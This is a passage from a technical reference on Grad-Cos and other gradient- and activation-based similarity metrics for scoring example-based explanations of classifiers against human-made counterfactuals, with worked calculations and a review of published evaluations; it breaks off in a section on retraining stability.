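# Grad-Cos and other latent-space similarity metrics for comparing machine explanations with human data

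## What is compared when an explanation is scored against human data?

Example-based explanation explains a machine learning model's prediction by showing a similar case from the training data, a typical member of a class, or an altered version of the input that would have received a different label. Researchers often judge these examples by measuring how close they are to something else, such as an example that a person made for the same purpose. Many measure this inside the neural network whose prediction is being explained. Grad-Cos, for example, compares two inputs by the adjustments that each would produce in the network during training.

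Suppose a program that recognises handwritten digits labels a 5 as a 3. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) showed people errors like this one, along with the program's label and the correct label, and asked them to change the image with an on-screen pen and eraser so that the program would get it right. One participant might redraw the digit as a clear 5, with a flat bar on top and a round bowl below. An algorithm that searches for the smallest change that turns the label from 3 to 5 might alter only a handful of pixels and return an image that looks much like the original. Both new images show how the original could have been different and received the label 5. Which of them explains the error better, and how could that be measured numerically?

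To score an explanation against human data, a researcher has to choose two images, a way of writing each as a list of values, and a rule that turns the two lists into a single number. The values can be the images' pixels or can come from inside the program.

### From a digit to a distance

A classifier computes a predicted probability for each of a fixed set of classes, here the digits 0 to 9, and assigns the input to the class with the highest probability. Suppose the misread 5 receives a probability of 0.60 for 3, 0.30 for 5, and 0.10 spread over the other digits (these figures are invented).

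The loss measures how badly these probabilities fit a given label. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, use the standard form, the cross-entropy, for an input $x$ with label $y$:

$$\ell(x, y; \theta) = -\log p(y \mid x; \theta)$$

The misread digit has a loss of −log 0.30, or about 1.20, when its label is 5. The loss would fall to about 0.05 if the classifier gave the class 5 a probability of 0.95. The same image has a loss of only 0.51 when its label is 3, so the loss depends on both the image and the label.

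The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts until the average loss over the training examples is low. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter, giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly while the others stayed fixed. A training step moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient to reduce the loss.

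The hidden layers of a neural network lie between its input and its output. Each one turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activations. If these activations are treated as coordinates, each image is a point in what is called the latent space. Two 5s in different handwriting may share few inked pixels but still lie close together in this space if training has made the network respond to their shared shape. Hanawa and colleagues take the coordinates either from the last hidden layer, just before the output, or from all hidden layers joined end to end.

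What remains is the rule for comparing two vectors $a$ and $b$. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

where $\|a\|$ is the length of $a$. The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences between entries, $\sum_i |a_i - b_i|$, and the L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2}$.

The rules can disagree about which of two vectors is closer to a third, because cosine depends only on direction, while L2 distance also depends on length. The vector (6, 8) points the same way as (3, 4) and is twice as long. Their cosine is 50/(5 × 10) = 1, the highest possible value, although their L1 distance is 7 and their L2 distance is 5. The vector (4, 3) has the same length as (3, 4) but points in a slightly different direction, so their cosine is 0.96 and their L2 distance is about 1.4. The closer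 vector to (3, 4) is therefore (6, 8) by cosine but (4, 3) by L2.

Grad-Cos takes the cosine between two loss gradients, which have one entry per model parameter. Activation similarity takes a cosine or a distance between two sets of hidden-layer activations. Delaney and colleagues classify Grad-Cos as latent-space similarity, which is fairly common, even though it doesn't compare activations.

### Which examples serve as explanations

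The query is the input whose prediction needs explaining, here the 5 misread as a 3. One way to explain the prediction is to show a training image that resembles the query by some measure and has the label the classifier gave the query. For the misread 5, this might be a training 3 with a short top bar. Hanawa and colleagues formalise this with a relevance metric, a function that scores every training example against the query. The example with the highest score becomes the explanation.

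A prototype is an example, or an average of examples, that represents a whole class. One could show the misread 5 next to a typical 3 and a typical 5 so that the viewer can see where it falls between them.

A counterfactual is an altered version of the query that the classifier assigns to another class, called the counterfactual class. In the definition that Delaney and colleagues use, the classifier assigns the query $I$ to class $y$ and a candidate counterfactual $I'$ to a contrasting class $y'$. The algorithm's image always meets this condition because the search stops only when the label changes. A person editing with a pen aims for class 5 but may not reach it, so the classifier must be run on the human edit to check whether it succeeded.

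Researchers can use the same metric to select an explanation from the training data or to grade one that another method has produced. When grading, they can use a human edit in two ways. They can treat the edit as a target and measure the distance from the algorithm's counterfactual to it. Or, as Delaney and colleagues do, they can measure how far the counterfactual and the edit each lie from a common reference point, such as the query or a prototype of the class 5, and compare the two scores. With this second approach, a counterfactual may be exactly as far from the query as the human edit is and still look nothing like the edit.

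### Faithfulness and plausibility

"Better" is ambiguous in the question about the two altered 5s. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from plausibility, how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. Their example is a system with an added component that is trained on human-written justifications to justify each decision. Its text will sound right, but nothing ensures that it reflects how the system reached the decision. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) raises a similar concern about language models that explain their own answers, and describes those explanations as plausible by default. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a convincing but unfaithful explanation could be the worst combination in a courtroom, since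 a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending may mistake the accompanying explanation for the model's real grounds.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness. They reason that people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They extend the argument to reference answers supplied by people, because these reflect people's beliefs about what the model should do.

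On this argument, the human edit of the misread 5 is evidence about plausibility, because the person who made it knows what a 5 looks like but almost nothing about the network. The few pixels the algorithm changed are modest evidence of faithfulness. Changing them does change the label, which is a fact about the classifier, but this leaves open why those pixels matter so much. Measuring inside the network doesn't remove the difficulty, because a score can depend on every parameter of the model and still measure how close an explanation is to a person's drawing.

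Tests of faithfulness have to probe the model. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes these tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose conclusions can change from one task or model to another.

### Produced examples, ratings and similarity judgements

The phrase "human data" covers three things that researchers collect in different ways. One is examples that people produce, such as the redrawn 5 or the words that annotators highlight in a text to justify its label. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often quantify plausibility by how closely a model's highlights resemble human ones. Produced examples record what people offer before a machine has suggested anything. They do not show what else the same people would accept. For example, someone who draws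 a 5 with a flat top may be just as content with a curly one.

The human data can be ratings that people give to finished explanations. In studies by Förster and colleagues, which Delaney and colleagues review, participants rated counterfactuals for typicality, realism and suitability. Delaney and colleagues object that this treats people as passive recipients of whatever the machine generates. The objection has some force, since ratings can rank the explanations shown without revealing that people would have wanted something quite different.

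Similarity judgements involve no explanation. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) collected 484,000 of them for *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, using image patches 64 pixels square. In most trials, a person saw an original patch with two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the original, which took about three seconds. In a smaller set of trials, the person saw two patches for one second each and reported whether they were the same or different. People agreed with one another on the closer patch 73.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They may have disagreed partly because similarity depends on which features are compared. Zhang and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a red circle is more similar to a red square or to a blue circle, which depends on whether colour or shape counts.

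A metric may match one of these kinds of data and fail to match another. If people saw the misread 5 and the algorithm's counterfactual for a second each, most would probably call them the same image, and the small pixel distance between the two agrees with that judgement. If the same people rated the counterfactual as an explanation of what would make the digit a 5, many would presumably rate it low, because hardly anyone would have drawn it. Treating the small distance as a sign of a good explanation would contradict those ratings. For the same reason, success on the patches of Zhang and colleagues is weak evidence about explanations. They chose small patches partly to keep high-level meaning from influencing the judgements, and a 5 differs from a 3 mostly in high-level meaning.

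### Why pixel distance is a poor stand-in

L1 and L2 distances on pixels are easy to compute, but they compare each pixel separately, so a shift that a reader would barely notice can produce a larger distance than the loss of a whole stroke. Suppose the digit contains an upright stroke one pixel wide and ten pixels tall, with ink as 1 and paper as 0. Erasing the stroke changes ten pixels, for an L1 distance of 10 and an L2 distance of about 3.2. Moving it one pixel to the right changes twenty pixels, because ten lose ink and ten gain it, for distances of 20 and about 4.5.

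Pixel-by-pixel distance can also disagree with how people judge the quality of photographs. In *Mean Squared Error*, Wang and Bovik (2009) distorted a portrait of Einstein and computed the mean squared error, the average of the squared pixel differences, which ranks distorted versions of one image exactly as L2 distance does. Versions with changed contrast, shifted brightness, added noise, heavy compression or blur all scored between 306 and 313, although some looked nearly perfect and others badly damaged. Small shifts, rotations and changes of scale scored between 577 and 873 with a negligible loss of perceived quality. Wang and Bovik attribute the failure to information the formula ignores, such as how the pixels are arranged. Shuffling the pixels of two images in the same way leaves the distance between them unchanged, even though the arrangement determines what the images show.

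The errors matter more when class membership is at stake, because two images separated by a small pixel distance can belong to different classes for a person but not for a classifier, or the reverse. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, changed 20 of the 784 pixels in a handwritten 3 so that people saw a 5, while some classifiers still labelled it a 3. Delaney and colleagues point to pixel changes that flip a classifier's label but are too slight for people to see.

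Data support measuring similarity inside a network. When Zhang and colleagues checked metrics against their human choices, L2 distance on pixels agreed with people 63.2% of the time, and distances between the activations of three trained image classifiers agreed 67.0% to 68.9% of the time. People agree with each other 73.9% of the time, so the networks close between a third and a little over half of the gap. Sjögren, Pihlgren and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Flaws of Deep Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, found flaws in such distances too, using images built to challenge them. A more accurate network does not necessarily supply a better metric, according to earlier work that *A Systematic Performance Analysis of Deep Perceptual Loss Networks* (2023) reviews.

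Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if it always places an image closer to others with the same label than to any with a different one. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that matches human labels on every input, because anyone with the distance could label a new image by copying the label of its nearest neighbour. A trained network solves the labelling task approximately, so it is a reasonable place to look for a distance. But the network that misclassified the 5 also supplies the distance, and that image may well lie among the 3s in its latent space.

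## How is Grad-Cos computed, and what moves the score?

Two images have a high Grad-Cos if training on each would push the network's parameters in the same direction, even when their pixels have little in common. That direction depends on each image's label as well as the image itself, so the same pair can have very different scores under different labels.

### The calculation

The researcher takes a trained network, keeps its parameters fixed, and gives each of the two images a label. Running image A through the network gives the loss for A's label. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for working backwards from a loss to its slope with respect to every parameter, then produces the gradient. The same steps for image B produce a second gradient, and Grad-Cos is the cosine between the two:

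$$\text{Grad-Cos}(A,B) = \frac{\nabla_\theta \ell(A)\cdot\nabla_\theta \ell(B)}{\|\nabla_\theta \ell(A)\|\,\|\nabla_\theta \ell(B)\|}$$

A score of 1 means both images would move the parameters in exactly the same direction. A score of −1 means the directions are opposite, so a small step that improves the fit to one image worsens the fit to the other.

Each gradient contains one number per network parameter, so it can be very long. A small network that Hanawa and colleagues trained on handwritten digits has about 12,000 parameters, and one of their networks for colour photographs has 2.2 million. Choosing an explanation from the training set requires a gradient for every training image. *Neural Random Projection* (2020) therefore proposes a shorter representation that needs only a forward pass through the network and no gradients.

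Unlike training images, a query has no label. Hanawa and colleagues label it with the class the network predicted, because the prediction is what needs explaining. The 5 that the program misclassified as a 3 would therefore be labeled a 3. For a human edit, the researcher can use either the class the person intended or the class the network assigns to the finished drawing, and these may differ.

### What a training step on one image does to another

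A training step on B changes the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \ell(B)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If the step is small, the loss on A changes by roughly the gradient of A's loss multiplied by the change in the parameters. This first-order expansion gives

$$\ell(A;\,\theta - \eta\nabla_\theta \ell(B)) \approx \ell(A;\theta) - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \ell(A)\cdot\nabla_\theta \ell(B)$$

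The dot product at the end is Grad-Dot. A training step on B lowers the loss on A by about the step size times Grad-Dot, or raises it if Grad-Dot is negative. For example, if a network has two parameters and the gradients are (0.3, 0.4) for A and (0.4, 0.3) for B, then Grad-Dot is 0.24, and a step of size 0.01 on B lowers the loss on A by about 0.0024.

A third image, C, has the gradient (8, −1). Its Grad-Dot with A is 2.0, more than eight times B's, because its gradient is so long. But C's gradient points about 60 degrees away from A's, while B's points only 16 degrees away. Grad-Cos therefore reverses the order, with 0.96 for B and 0.50 for C.

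Hanawa and colleagues found this problem in practice. On a set of small colour photographs, Grad-Dot kept selecting a few training images with exceptionally long gradients, whatever the query's class. An image that the network fits badly tends to have a long gradient because there is still a large error to correct. Grad-Dot can therefore favour odd or mislabelled images, which make poor explanations.

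Dividing by the lengths solves this problem, but the score then no longer measures how much the loss changes. It instead compares the effects of two training steps on A's loss. Among small parameter steps of a given length, the one directly against A's gradient lowers A's loss the most. Grad-Cos is the fraction of that reduction achieved by a step of the same length against B's gradient. In the example, that fraction is 96%.

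Delaney and colleagues give the cosine formula but describe it as how much the loss changes after a small update, which is what Grad-Dot measures. The difference matters for prototypes because if the network already fits both a prototype and an edit almost perfectly, training on one will hardly change the loss on the other, yet their Grad-Cos may be close to 1.

Grad-Dot is also a simplified form of the influence function, which estimates how much the loss on a test input would rise if one example were missing from the training set. The influence function places the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, between the two gradients. Hanawa and colleagues skipped the influence function for their network with 2.2 million parameters because the inverse took too long to compute.

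### Gradients of the output and gradients of the loss

Comparing data through gradients began with statistical models that don't use class labels. In 1998, Jaakkola and Haussler proposed the Fisher kernel, which starts from a probability model fitted to a dataset. It describes each item by the gradient of that item's log-likelihood, which shows how the model's parameters would have to change to fit the item better. In *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector* (2013), Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues apply this to photographs by cutting each one into small patches, modeling the patches with a mixture of Gaussian distributions, and rescaling the gradient by the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model is to each parameter.

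Hanawa and colleagues trace the use of a cosine between gradients to *Large-Scale Image Retrieval with Compressed Fisher Vectors* (Perronnin and colleagues, 2010). Sánchez and colleagues explain why dividing each gradient by its length helped. Suppose two photographs show the same car, which fills most of one picture and a small corner of the other. Ordinary background contributes almost nothing to the gradient, because the model's parameters already fit typical patches as well as they can. The gradient is therefore roughly the car's contribution multiplied by the share of the picture that the car occupies. Dividing by the length cancels that share, so the two photographs receive similar vectors. The dot product of these rescaled vectors is the cosine between the original gradients.

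Charpiat, Girard and colleagues applied the idea to trained neural networks in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (2021, first presented at a conference in 2019). They had trained a network to align satellite images with maps of buildings, and it cut the median error from 18 pixels to 3.5 even though the training maps were misaligned. They suspected that label errors had averaged out across similar inputs. To test this, they needed to know which inputs the network treated as similar.

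For a network with a single output $f_\theta$, they consider a parameter change just large enough to raise the output for an input $x$ by a small amount, and calculate how far the output for another input $x'$ moves with it. The ratio of the two movements is the dot product of the two gradients divided by the squared length of the gradient for $x$. This ratio changes when $x$ and $x'$ trade places, so they also define two symmetric versions, the plain dot product and the cosine:

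$$k^C_\theta(x,x') = \frac{\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x')}{\|\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\|\,\|\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x')\|}$$

The measure from Charpiat and colleagues resembles Grad-Cos, but it uses gradients of the output and needs no label. They avoid the loss on purpose, because a measure based on it would depend on the training criterion as well as the network. They add that, with noisy labels, the gradient of the loss with respect to the output points in random directions at the end of training, because only label error that the network could not fit remains. *Neural Random Projection* likewise describes their measure as a cosine between gradients of the network. Hanawa and colleagues, and later Delaney and colleagues, cite Charpiat and colleagues for the loss-gradient version, which is a different measure.

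The two versions are closely related in classifiers. When a network has several outputs, Charpiat and colleagues build a matrix of gradient dot products, with one entry for every pairing of an output for $x$ with an output for $x'$. For classifiers they suggest using $-\log p(c)$ as the output for class $c$. This is the cross-entropy loss when the label is $c$, so each entry is the Grad-Dot of the two inputs under one pair of labels. A digit classifier has 100 such entries. Charpiat and colleagues normalise the matrix and average its diagonal to get a single score without choosing a label. Grad-Cos takes only the entry for the two inputs' labels and divides it by the lengths of the two gradients. Charpiat and colleagues use a label only as a shortcut for tasks with many classes, where they treat the problem as the correct class against the rest.

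Seldon, a company that publishes tools for explaining models, uses the loss version in its software. In an example from its documentation, the user supplies a network and a cross-entropy loss and selects Grad-Cos by name.

### The linear case

Hanawa and colleagues show what the label does by working out Grad-Cos for the simplest classifier. This model has no hidden layers. It computes a score for each class $c$ as a weighted sum of the pixels, $\langle w_c, x\rangle$, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. The cross-entropy loss is then

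$$\ell(x,y) = -\langle w_y, x\rangle + \log \sum_{c} \exp\langle w_c, x\rangle$$

Differentiating with respect to the weights of class $c$ gives $r_c\,x$, where $r_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$, minus one if $c$ is the label. The list of these differences is the residual. The whole gradient thus consists of one copy of the image for each class, multiplied by that class's entry in the residual. For a second image $x'$ with residual $r'$, the dot product is

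$$\sum_c r_c\,r'_c\,\langle x, x'\rangle = \langle r, r'\rangle\,\langle x, x'\rangle$$

The length of each gradient also splits, into the length of the residual times the length of the image. Dividing by both lengths leaves

$$\text{Grad-Cos} = \cos(r, r')\,\cos(x, x')$$

The first factor compares the errors in the two predictions, given the labels, and the second compares the images without using their labels.

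The model gives the misread 5 a probability of 0.60 for 3 and 0.30 for 5. If the image is labelled 3, its residual is −0.40 for 3, 0.30 for 5 and 0.0125 for each of the other eight digits. If it is labelled 5, the residual is 0.60 for 3 and −0.70 for 5, with the others unchanged. The cosine between these two residuals is −0.97. In a linear model, the image therefore has a Grad-Cos of −0.97 with itself when one copy is labelled 3 and the other 5, although the distance between the copies is zero in any latent space. With only two classes, the score would be exactly −1 in both linear models and deep networks, because residuals under opposite labels point in opposite directions.

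Hanawa and colleagues note that the residual's entry for the label is never positive and its other entries are never negative, so the residual factor for two images with the same label is never below zero. With a little more algebra, we can show that the factor is at least 0.5 when the labels match and at most 0.5 when they differ. Training images with the query's label therefore have a large advantage before the images themselves are compared, which matters when interpreting the near-perfect record of Grad-Cos at retrieving examples of the predicted class.

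Hanawa and colleagues compared the residual factor with the full score in a deep network and concluded that the residual factor plays an essential part there too. They also tested it alone on a harder task. They merged the original classes into two large groups, trained a network on the groups, and checked whether the best-scoring training image came from the same original class as the query. The residual factor did no better than chance, and they conjectured that Grad-Cos needs the whole gradient to work well. But with only two groups, the residual factor could not have done better, because all residuals with the same label point in the same direction and every training image in the query's group therefore scores 1. The test cannot show whether residuals would carry useful information about finer classes in a network with more than two outputs.

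The image factor is also partly arbitrary, because it depends on how the pixels are coded. Two digits on a grid of 784 pixels, each with 100 fully inked pixels and none in common, have a cosine of 0 if paper is coded as 0 and ink as 1. Delaney and colleagues scaled their digits to run from −0.5 to 0.5. On that scale, the same pair has a cosine of 0.49, because the shared blank areas count as agreement.

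### Networks with hidden layers

Similar products appear in every layer of a deeper network. In a fully connected layer, each unit takes a weighted sum of all the activations from the layer before, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a simple function. Let $a$ be the activations that enter the layer, and let $\delta$ be its error signal, the slope of the loss with respect to each unit's sum. Raising the weight from activation $i$ to unit $j$ by a tiny amount raises that unit's sum by $a_i$ times the amount, and so changes the loss by $\delta_j a_i$ times the amount. The gradient for that weight is therefore $\delta_j a_i$. Multiplying the gradients of two images weight by weight and adding up the results gives $\langle\delta,\delta'\rangle\langle a,a'\rangle$ for the layer. A bias acts like a weight on an activation that always equals 1, so the total over all layers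 $l$ is

$$\text{Grad-Dot} = \sum_l \langle \delta_l, \delta'_l\rangle\,\big(\langle a_{l-1}, a'_{l-1}\rangle + 1\big)$$

Each layer contributes the similarity of the error signals multiplied by the similarity of the activations. Charpiat and colleagues derive the same structure for gradients of the output, with each unit's effect on the output replacing the error signal. They see this as an advantage over ordinary activation similarity, in which the researcher has to choose a layer or layer weights more or less arbitrarily. Here the network and the two inputs determine the weights.

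In the last layer, the error signal is the residual. Backpropagation computes the error signals of earlier layers from it, so the label affects every term in the sum. Many networks use units that replace negative values with zero, and the activations from these units cannot have a negative dot product. In a layer that receives them, the error signals alone determine the sign of the contribution. Grad-Cos is the total divided by the product of the lengths of the two full gradients, so layers where both images have long gradients dominate the score.

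Delaney and colleagues used a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. The gradient for a shared weight adds up the contributions from all positions, so the dot product of two images' gradients compares every position in one image with every position in the other. Charpiat and colleagues point out that a high score therefore requires only that the first layer's activations have similar averages over the image, weighted by their effect on the output, and not that they match at each position. This makes the measure more tolerant of small shifts. If a stroke moves one pixel to the right and the error signals move with it, the sum for that layer stays the same except for edge effects, while the pixel distance changes.

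Each layer's contribution to Grad-Cos depends partly on activation similarity, but the error signals can enlarge that contribution, shrink it or reverse its sign. Grad-Cos is therefore not strictly a latent-space distance.

### How labels and confidence change the score

The residual factor can change the ranking of two explanations even if their images are equally similar to the prototype. The following example is this reference's own calculation and uses invented probabilities for a three-class classifier. The classifier assigns a query to class 2, and class 1 is the counterfactual class. One edit of the query reaches class 1 with high confidence, and another only just crosses the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Two prototypes of class 1, P and Q, have probabilities of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.98, 0.019, 0.001). The image similarity is the same for every pair of edit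 and prototype, so only the residual factor varies.

| Image | Predicted probabilities | Label | Residual factor with P | Residual factor with Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident edit | (0.94, 0.03, 0.03) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Boundary edit | (0.51, 0.48, 0.01) | 1 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Query | (0.40, 0.59, 0.01) | 1 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Query | (0.40, 0.59, 0.01) | 2 | −0.86 | −1.00 |

The residuals are (−0.06, 0.03, 0.03) for the confident edit and (−0.02, 0.01, 0.01) for P. The first is exactly three times the second, so their cosine is 1. The boundary edit's residual, (−0.49, 0.48, 0.01), points in a different direction, and its cosine with P's residual is 0.87.

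The results for Q show that the score depends on how the network divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes, rather than on its confidence. Q is just as confident as P, yet compared with Q, the boundary edit scores 1.00 and the confident edit 0.89. P's remaining 0.02 is split equally between classes 2 and 3, as is the confident edit's remaining 0.06. Q's remaining 0.02 goes almost entirely to class 2, as does the boundary edit's remaining 0.49. The amount of remaining probability affects only the length of the residual, which the cosine removes.

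Confidence still has an indirect effect. An image just across the boundary from class 2 will usually have most of its remaining probability on class 2, while a confident image may have its small remainder anywhere. On digits, Delaney and colleagues report an average confidence of 0.94 for human edits and between 0.33 and 0.66 for those of four algorithms. Whether their higher confidence raises or lowers the human edits' residual factor depends on the prototypes, particularly on how the network splits the last one or two per cent of their probability. For a prototype given a probability of 0.9999 for its class, the split of the last 0.0001 sets the direction of the residual. If the computer rounds the probability to exactly 1, the gradient is zero and the cosine is undefined.

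The effect can outweigh a visible difference between images. Suppose that in a linear model, the boundary edit has an image similarity of 0.80 to P and the confident edit has 0.72. Multiplying by the residual factors gives Grad-Cos scores of 0.70 and 0.72, so the edit that looks less like the prototype scores slightly higher. With Q as the prototype, the scores would be 0.80 and 0.64.

The label matters even more for the query. With label 1, the query's residual factor with P is 0.87, the same to two decimals as the boundary edit's, even though only the edit changes the predicted class. With the network's predicted label, 2, the query's factor is −0.86, and the boundary edit seems to bring the image much closer to the prototype. Almost all of that apparent gain comes from changing the label from 2 to 1. Delaney and colleagues score both queries and counterfactuals against prototypes of the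 counterfactual class, so the size of the gap between them depends on which label the query is given.

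## How well does Grad-Cos pass its tests, and how stable is it?

The main evidence for Grad-Cos comes from Hanawa and colleagues, who compared it with 13 other relevance metrics and recommended it for choosing training examples as explanations. Nine of the 14 metrics apply L2 distance, cosine or the dot product to the raw input, the last hidden layer, or all hidden layers joined. The other five use loss gradients: Grad-Cos, Grad-Dot, the influence function, a cosine version of the influence function, and the Fisher kernel, which replaces the Hessian in the influence function with the Fisher information.

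The six datasets consist of handwritten digits, small colour photographs, questions, news items, and two tables of measurements, one of vehicles and one of image regions. For each dataset, Hanawa and colleagues trained a logistic regression (a linear classifier) and one or two neural networks. The smallest of these 13 models has 76 parameters and the largest has 2.2 million. The researchers ran every test ten times, each time with a newly trained model and 500 randomly drawn test items.

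### Three minimal requirements

The model randomization test checks whether a metric depends on the model. Hanawa and colleagues rank the training examples by their relevance to a query, once with the trained model and once with a model that has random parameters. They compare the two rankings using the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. A metric that gives the same ranking in both cases cannot reflect anything the model learned, so its explanations cannot be faithful.

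The identical class test checks whether an explanation is plausible. To pass, the training example with the highest score must belong to the class that the model predicted for the query. If a model classifies a digit as a 3 and the explanation is a training image of an 8, the user will probably distrust the model, even when 3 is correct.

In the identical subclass test, the harder task with merged classes, the best-scoring training example must come from the query's original class. Hanawa and colleagues merge the classes into two groups at random and use only queries that the model puts in the right group. If 3 and 8 are both in group A, the best-scoring example for a 3 should be another 3, not an 8.

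Hanawa and colleagues call these three tests minimal requirements. Failing one is a reason to reject a metric, but a metric can pass all three and still choose poor explanations. The table gives the average success rates for six of the metrics.

| Metric | Randomization test | Class test | Subclass test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Cos | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Last-layer cosine | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
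| All-layer cosine | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Raw-input cosine | failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Grad-Dot | passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Influence function | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |

Grad-Dot does badly because of its preference for long gradients, which the influence function shares. Let $g_q$ be the query's gradient, $g_i$ that of a suitable training example and $g_j$ that of an unsuitable one. The unsuitable example is certain to get the higher dot product if

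$$\|g_i\| < \|g_j\|\cos(g_q, g_j)$$

A gradient 20 times as long as the suitable one therefore gives a larger dot product whenever its cosine is above 0.05. The same applies to the influence function and the Fisher kernel, because both are dot products of rescaled gradients. Hanawa and colleagues divided both by the lengths, which raised the influence function's average on the class test from 0.372 to 0.779 and the Fisher kernel's from 0.23 to about 0.96. Much of the success of Grad-Cos thus comes from this division, which other gradient metrics can also use.

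### How much of the success comes from the label?

Grad-Cos's near-perfect class score should count for less, because the residual factor favours training examples with the query's label, while activation similarity does not use labels. A rule that ignored the images and picked any training example with the predicted label would score 1.000, slightly better than Grad-Cos. Last-layer cosine would also score 1.000 if the researcher searched only the examples with that label.

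A metric can pass the test without finding an image that looks anything like the query. For example, the logistic regression for colour photographs classified only 35% of test images correctly, yet Grad-Cos returned an image of the predicted class essentially every time. Cosine on the raw pixels did so for 26% of queries.

In the subclass test, where the label cannot help to choose within the query's group, the lead of Grad-Cos over all-layer cosine shrinks to 0.015. Grad-Cos averages 0.753 and all-layer cosine 0.738, with standard deviations across models of 0.196 and 0.166. This lead depends on which models are averaged. The Grad-Cos average includes six logistic regressions, which have no hidden layers and so no all-layer cosine score. On the seven neural networks in both averages, Grad-Cos scores about 0.72 and all-layer cosine about 0.74.

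| Data and network | Grad-Cos | All-layer cosine | Raw-input cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, convolutional | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Photographs, small convolutional | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Photographs, MobileNetV2 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Questions, recurrent | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| News items, recurrent | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Vehicles, fully connected | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Image regions, fully connected | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

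Grad-Cos does better than all-layer cosine on text and vehicles but worse on photographs and image regions. The largest gap is on MobileNetV2, the network with 2.2 million parameters, where Grad-Cos trails by 0.17. The digit test hardly separates the metrics because comparing raw pixels already finds the right digit 95% of the time.

The low scores on photographs may be partly due to the networks, because no metric computed inside a network can recover subclasses that the network no longer distinguishes. When Hanawa and colleagues plotted the activations of all hidden layers, they found fairly clear clusters for digits and questions but only vague ones for photographs and news items.

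All-layer cosine failed the randomization test because its rankings from the trained network and the random one were too similar, with a correlation of 0.78 on digits and 0.77 on image regions. On photographs the correlation was 0.09 or less. A convolutional network with random parameters apparently preserves much of the pixel similarity between digits, so the score can be high even when training contributed little. The boundary between passing and failing is loose, however. Hanawa and colleagues passed last-layer cosine, although its correlation reached 0.60 on image regions.

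Grad-Cos had correlations within 0.07 of zero on every model, but random numbers generated from the parameters would also pass this test. In logistic regression, the image factor does not depend on the parameters, so the change in the ranking must come entirely from the residuals. A model with random parameters assigns different probabilities to the classes and will often predict another class for the query. The test shows that Grad-Cos depends on the model, but it cannot show that the highest-scoring training example helped produce the prediction.

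### Influence functions answer a different question

Influence functions scored only 0.372 on the class test, but they estimate the effect of removing a training example, and an example can closely resemble the query without its removal making any difference. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021) gives the example of two similar training points near the boundary between two classes. Removing both moves the boundary a long way, but removing just one barely moves it because the other holds it in place. Either point might still serve well as an illustration, despite having little influence by itself.

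K and Søgaard also object to the class test because examples from one class can shape predictions of another. A model learning to recognise strings that contain the letter *a* needs strings without it just as much. They are right about what causes predictions, but their objection has less force against Hanawa and colleagues, who wanted a similar case to show to a user. A user would find it strange to be shown a string without an *a* as the reason the model found an *a* in another string. The class test therefore shows that influence functions choose odd-looking illustrations, but it is very little evidence of whether they identify the examples that influenced a prediction.

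Checking an influence estimate directly requires removing a training example, retraining, and measuring the change in loss. K and Søgaard did this and found that the measured influence depended heavily on the network's random starting parameters. Between two starting points, the rank correlation of the measured influences was 0.04 on digits and 0.004 on letters. An approximation can hardly be accurate if the quantity it approximates varies this much between runs.

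Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that the approximation assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, where the loss curves upward in every direction. Researchers rarely train neural networks to such a point, and the loss is often flat or curves downward in some directions. Adding a small constant, called damping, makes the Hessian invertible, but K and Søgaard found that small changes in this constant changed the scores considerably. Grad-Cos avoids these problems by leaving out the Hessian, but as a result it does not estimate the effect of removing an example.

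### What happens when the network is retrained

K and Søgaard also tested how much each method's scores change when the network is retrained. They used 1,000 handwritten 0s and 1s and about 800 handwritten As and Bs, with small convolutional networks that classified at least 95% of the test images correctly. Between runs they changed the starting parameters, the order of the training data or the batch size (the number of examples in each training step). For each of 200 test images, they compared each method's scores for all the training examples between the two networks.

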